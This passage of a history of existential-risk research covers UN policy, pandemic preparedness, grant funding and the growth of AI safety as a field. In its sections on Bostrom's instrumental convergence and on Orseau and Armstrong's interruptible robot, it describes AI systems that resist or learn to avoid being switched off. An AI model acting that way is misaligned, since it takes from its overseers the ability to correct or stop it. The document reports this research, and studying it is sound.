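Researchers had been visiting the United Nations for years, and Bostrom spoke there in October 2015. Ord later advised the Secretary-General's office. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), António Guterres proposed regular reports on global risks and a special envoy for future generations. Both proposals fit Ord's concerns, but they also suited diplomats who wanted action on climate change, so it is hard to judge how much he influenced them.

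In September 2024 the UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which refers to existential risks. Almost every government accepted the term, which was an achievement for a field that had needed a broader name in 2008 to attract specialists. But the Pact is not a treaty, so it does not legally bind governments, and it sets aside no budget for existential risk.

The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council also commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani. A commissioned report is better evidence of an agency's interest than one sent uninvited. The review was supposed to inform a briefing note on hazards that could become catastrophic, but it came out in May 2025, two years after the note. Presumably the people who wrote the note saw earlier drafts, since the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute worked on both documents.

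Sundaram and Mani found that governments manage most of these risks one hazard at a time and rarely plan for the most extreme cases. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. When Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking it in 2022, the complaint went to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. New START was the only nuclear arms control agreement left between the United States and Russia when Sundaram and Mani wrote, and it expired in February 2026.

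The best example in their review is planetary defence. NASA and FEMA had run a series of exercises to practise responding to an asteroid, as had specialists at their international conferences. The exercises showed that countries needed to coordinate better, and after recommendations at the UN in 2013, governments and observatories set up two networks. One tracks dangerous objects and issues warnings, and the other helps space agencies plan missions together to deflect them. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, whose chance of hitting Earth rose above 1%, the threshold for a response. The warning network shared its data with governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out an impact by April 2025.

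This lasting institution came mainly from astronomers and space agencies rather than from researchers on catastrophic risk in general. They had some advantages that biological weapons don't offer. No one defends an asteroid, its orbit is public, and telescope observations can settle within months whether it will hit Earth.

### Covid-19 as a test

The Covid-19 pandemic was the closest the field has come to a test of one of its warnings. Respondents to the 2008 survey typically thought a natural pandemic on this scale was more likely than not before 2100. Sundaram and Mani say Covid-19 was not a global catastrophe under most definitions. It probably was under Bostrom and Cirkovic's looser definition, since the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

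Specialists had given governments specific advice before COVID-19. In 2017 researchers at the Oxford institute called for international plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy funded heavily, helped run an exercise about a fictional new coronavirus. Afterwards the organisers urged governments to keep travel and trade going in a severe pandemic. A few months later nearly every country restricted travel. Several islands that closed their borders early, such as New Zealand, had few deaths in the first year, so it is unclear whether governments should have followed the advice on travel.

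The same centre had also helped rank countries by how prepared they were. The United States came first and Britain second, and both then suffered badly. The ranking measured things like laboratories and written plans, which don't help much if leaders act late. Sundaram and Mani describe a similar problem with the WHO's legally binding health regulations, which many governments applied only in part or ignored. The field was right that a pandemic was likely and that the world was not ready, but it was much worse at predicting which countries would cope.

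Some researchers turned to COVID-19 once it was spreading. At Oxford, Jan Kulveit and others started the Epidemic Forecasting project in spring 2020. That December, he and colleagues published a study in *Science* comparing the measures 41 countries took in the first wave. They estimated that closing schools and universities reduced transmission by roughly two-fifths, as did limiting gatherings to ten people. Stay-at-home orders added comparatively little if the other measures were already in place.

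If each infected person would otherwise infect 3.3 others, the two measures together would reduce that to about 1.2. Closing some businesses as well could bring it below one, and the epidemic would shrink. The estimates had large margins of error, partly because governments often introduced several measures within days of each other. Still, the research addressed a question ministers were facing that winter.

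Most of the field had less to offer during the emergency, and it published fewer papers in 2020 than in 2019. Researchers were better able to explain afterwards what had gone wrong, and in 2022 a Cambridge group set out a research agenda on preparedness, early action, vaccines and other ways to slow an outbreak. Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic reported in July 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong disease, influenza, and had relied too much on a single worst-case scenario. The inquiry could legally demand documents and question ministers under oath, so its findings carry more weight than those of any institute promoting its own proposals. The findings broadly support what Ord and his colleagues had said about British planning, though many public health experts had said the same.

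Attention to pandemics lasted long enough for WHO members to adopt a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. Governments could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex covering how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

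## How AI risk grew into a field of its own

In the years after Covid-19 killed millions of people, the field put most of its new money and recruits into artificial intelligence, which had caused no disaster on anything like that scale. At the Oxford conference of 2008, one talk out of 21 had been about AI. The change began at Bostrom's institute, years before companies were selling chatbots, with a book that he had planned on a wider subject.

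### The chapter that took over the book

In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risk in general. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI soon got "out of hand", because the dangers of superintelligent machines went much deeper than expected. Bostrom let the chapter grow and published it as *Superintelligence* in 2014. While he was writing, a study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers.

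Bostrom's case relies heavily on two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make it kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. A machine told to make paperclips (Bostrom's example, from 2003) and a machine told to cure cancer would both do better if nobody switched them off, and both could use more computers, energy and money. Such a machine could resist its owners without any malice. If it became far more capable than they are, they might never get the chance to correct a mistake in its goals, so they would have to solve the problem before they built it.

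Eric Drexler, who had worked at the institute since 2011, raised one of the better objections in 2019. He argued that engineers seldom need a single machine with goals of its own and could get much the same benefits from a collection of narrower services. Sandberg thinks this anticipated much of what happened with language models. But companies have since put AI agents on the market too, so Drexler's argument shows only that people could avoid building them.

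The institute began acting on these ideas long before the book came out. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Conferences also helped people who worried about advanced AI get to know some of the people building it while both groups were still small. At the institute's Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, the organisers handed round an early manuscript, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke. In December 2012 Oxford hosted AGI-12, a conference for people trying to build AI with general abilities, and the institute held its own meeting on the consequences straight afterwards. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at another Oxford conference in September 2013.

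The timing of *Superintelligence* was lucky. Ough notes that a long slump in AI research was ending in the early 2010s, and the book reached readers who had just begun to see results. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Sam Altman, who would help found OpenAI the following year, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Its readers included people who were about to start AI companies, an audience that a book about a natural risk such as supervolcanoes could not have had.

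### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Jaan Tallinn paid for all of it. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015) page, the aim was to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. These rules probably made it easier for company researchers to admit worries that their employers might not have wanted made public.

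The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and three main results: an open letter with more than 8,600 signatures, a document setting out research priorities, and a $10 million gift from Musk. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk gave their agreement as his reason for donating, but he needed little persuading, because he already advised the Cambridge centre. CSER (2015) announced that most of the gift would fund technical research and the rest would go to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

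The 2008 conference brought together experts on many dangers, including nuclear proliferation, but few of them could do much about those dangers directly. At the Puerto Rico conference, some participants were building the technology they were discussing and could change their own research afterwards.

### Who received the money

Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grant program. The institute chose 37 of them, or about one in eight, and awarded about 7% of the money requested. The exact total is slightly uncertain. The annual report gives $7.1 million, but the individual grants it lists add up to $6.7 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million.

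| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning AI with human values | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Safety and ethical limits on collective decisions | $275,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
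| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when they face something unfamiliar | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Safe ways of developing superintelligence | $100,000 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |
| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI Impacts, a project on AI's future | $49,310 |

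About a third of the money went to Baum, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's colleagues, all of whom already worked on these risks. Much of the rest went to university computer scientists who did not, some of them prominent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Dietterich was president of the main American AI association, another grantee had held the same post, and Rossi was president of the field's leading international conference. Young researchers who wanted to work on safety could now point to these established scientists as examples.

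Some of the grants were small. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that her grant, together with $8,700 from the Oxford institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2017 she led a much-cited survey in which AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why it added $1,186,000 to this round. Musk provided at most $6 million, spread evenly over three years, so the institute could not have spent all of it if any of the projects it chose were shorter. Open Philanthropy's money solved this problem. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications.

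Open Philanthropy also disclosed close ties between some of the people involved. For example, it employed MIRI's former director, and two of its analysts shared a house with MIRI's current director. A rejected applicant could reasonably have wondered whether these ties affected the decision, though they don't show that MIRI's proposals were weak.

The organisers had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some good teams withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might help explain why the grants included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind the later AI boom.

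After a year and a half, the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy judged four of the projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and said it might have funded nine others itself. It had also become more worried that researchers were calling work AI safety when they would have done it anyway. The average project had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost, so it is understandable that people combined the grant with existing work.

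### Was there any science to do?

Many AI researchers doubted that AI posed such a risk. The philosophical argument that a future machine might resist its owners gave engineers nothing to test. Sandberg says the Oxford researchers responded by regularly attending AI conferences and publishing there, so they had to state their worries in terms that sceptical reviewers could check.

A 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong shows how this worked. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by trial and error, earning 1 point for a day spent carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for a day spent sorting them indoors. It rains on half the days, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, somebody switches it off and it earns nothing. The robot's average for working outside is therefore:

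0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Indoor work now looks better, so the robot stops going out. It has learned to avoid being switched off, although nobody programmed it to. The remedy is to have the robot learn as if the interruptions would not happen again, so that it still values a day outside at 1 point. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning method already does this under certain conditions, and that another needs only a small change. Their proof turned one of the worries in *Superintelligence* into a problem with a right answer, though it doesn't cover a machine clever enough to work out who controls the switch.

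Jan Leike spent time at the Oxford institute and then helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a system's answers and choose the better ones, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to produce answers that the second program rates highly. Ough writes that every major language model now depends on this method.

That answered the sceptics better than argument could. It also gave companies a commercial reason to hire safety researchers, because a model that does what people want is easier to sell. Companies have no similar commercial reason to support research on nuclear winter.

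### Berkeley, Oxford and the governments

In 2016 Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with colleagues at Cornell and Michigan. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million towards the launch, its biggest grant for AI risk up to then. The grant was about four-fifths the size of the whole 2015 round. Berkeley was a leading university for computer science, and doctoral students at the centre could specialise in safety without first having to explain the subject to their department.

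The Oxford institute had meanwhile concluded that a technical solution to AI risk would not be enough, because companies and governments might not use it. Allan Dafoe started its governance programme in 2017, and the team later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2018 the institute's researchers published reports on malicious uses of AI and on China's AI industry. Officials could act on both subjects without having a view on superintelligence.

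In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, renaming them the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The new names suggest that politicians valued the institutes' testing of AI models more than the safety concerns that had prompted it.

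Governments have moved slowly on some of the older requests. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute helped organise an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which more than 20,000 people signed. Eleven years later, in September 2026, the institute reported on a forum in New York that it had co-sponsored with six governments and several international bodies. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement in November.

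### The size of the change

*Whose Safety?* (2026) has the clearest figures on growth. They cover papers accepted at leading AI conferences and at three conferences on AI ethics.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The two-phrase search by Jehn and colleagues found just over 150 documents for 2023, about a quarter of them on AI. The conferences alone had roughly four times as many papers on AI safety that year. These counts use different definitions, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a search for the older field's vocabulary evidently misses most of the conference papers. AI safety researchers now have their own terms and meetings, as nuclear specialists have had since the 1940s.

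Staff numbers are less certain. Organisations that focus on AI safety had very roughly 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, when they were split fairly evenly between technical research and work on policy, governance and advocacy. By comparison, the Oxford institute had about 40 staff at its peak, across all its subjects. The AI safety figures leave out many people who study the subject in ordinary university departments, and include some who spend only part of their time on it. Nobody has made a comparable count for nuclear or biological risk.

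All these figures depend on what counts as safety. *The state of global AI research*, by ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, put safety at about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, four times the share that *Whose Safety?* found for 2020 at the conferences it studied. Researchers have no accepted definition of safety, so ETO wrote its own. Many of the papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) are about robots and other learning systems that need to explore without doing damage. That work is useful, but it need not concern extinction.

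The dates suggest that early organisers helped start the growth in AI safety research, but that most of it came after AI products reached the public. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), another review, found that publishing on value alignment began in earnest around 2015, the year of Musk's grants. *AI Safety for Everyone* dates the growth in safety papers from 2016 and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning. At the conferences covered in *Whose Safety?*, safety papers made up only one in 200 in 2020. Their number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's public release.

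### Handed on, or crowded out?

Sandberg describes AI as a success for the institute's "greenhouse" method of sheltering a topic until others can take it over. Much of the history supports him. Oxford hired people to work on AI safety when hardly anyone else did, Russell and others took the subject to larger universities, and governments eventually funded it. If the early researchers had waited until ChatGPT's release to start, the new institutes would have had far fewer experienced people to hire.

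Even so, AI does not quite fit Sandberg's gardening analogy. Planting out a seedling makes room for the next one, but the institute never moved on from AI. It started a few new programmes in its last years, but one of them, on digital minds, was also about AI. The governance team left because of a dispute with the university, not because the institute had finished with the topic.

The less flattering account is that AI drew money and people away from work on other catastrophes. At the end of 2015, the Future of Life Institute hoped to build a similar programme for biotechnology and to help prevent accidental nuclear war. Today it calls itself "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", although MIRI is more than a decade older. Baum ran an institute for catastrophic risks of every kind, but his 2015 grant was for work on superintelligence. Training programmes have dropped climate and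 other topics, and several general research groups have shrunk.

A risk's share of funding can fall without the amount falling. If a funder gives $10 million each to nuclear work and AI one year, then $10 million and $90 million a few years later, the nuclear share drops from 50% to 10% while the amount stays the same. The limited records available suggest that Open Philanthropy's spending on the other catastrophic risks stayed about level while its AI budget grew. There is also no sign that Musk would have given his $10 million to biosecurity if AI had not interested him. MacArthur chose to leave nuclear work, and Skoll had never put AI on his list.

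The argument that AI drew resources away from other risks is stronger for people than for money, because someone who moves to AI can't also keep modelling nuclear winter. At least one physicist made that move. Generalists are scarcer than money, and jobs in AI paid them better and came with a sense that time was short.

Ties to AI companies are another concern. Leike went from Oxford to OpenAI and then Anthropic, Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Amodei went from advising on safety grants to running one of the companies the field tries to keep safe. Musk co-founded OpenAI within a year of the Puerto Rico conference and later started a rival. These people may well have done more good inside the companies than they could have outside. But researchers who hope to be hired by a company, or who need its permission to examine its models, have a reason to avoid criticizing it.

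Companies also choose which safety questions their own researchers answer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, dividing the credit for joint papers. The companies it covers produced 255, or 20% of their generative AI papers, and the universities produced 438, or 14% of theirs. The companies' work was mostly on testing and aligning models, with little on policy or what happens after release. Testing and alignment help a company launch a product, whereas a study of the harm the product does afterwards could expose the company to legal risk.

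*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that AI safety researchers and those who study present harms, such as bias, mostly work in separate groups linked by a few people. *Whose Safety?* found that only 30 of 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at four leading AI conferences focused on race. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers while safety research grew, which is mild evidence against the idea that one topic must grow at another's expense.

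Better records could settle much of the question of whether AI has drawn money and staff away from other risks. Funders could publish their inflation-adjusted annual spending on each risk and say what they would have supported instead of AI. If spending on nuclear, biological and general work fell as AI spending rose, and donors named those subjects as their second choice, that would be good evidence of crowding out. For staff, researchers would need to interview people in AI safety who had trained in another risk and find out whether anyone filled the posts they left.

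Independence is harder to test, because nobody can see the papers that researchers decided not to write. One test would be to give a company's safety team and a group of outsiders the same access to the same model, have both write down their findings before the company sees them, and publish everything. If the outsiders regularly found serious faults that the company's team had left out, that would suggest the team's ties to the company were compromising its work.
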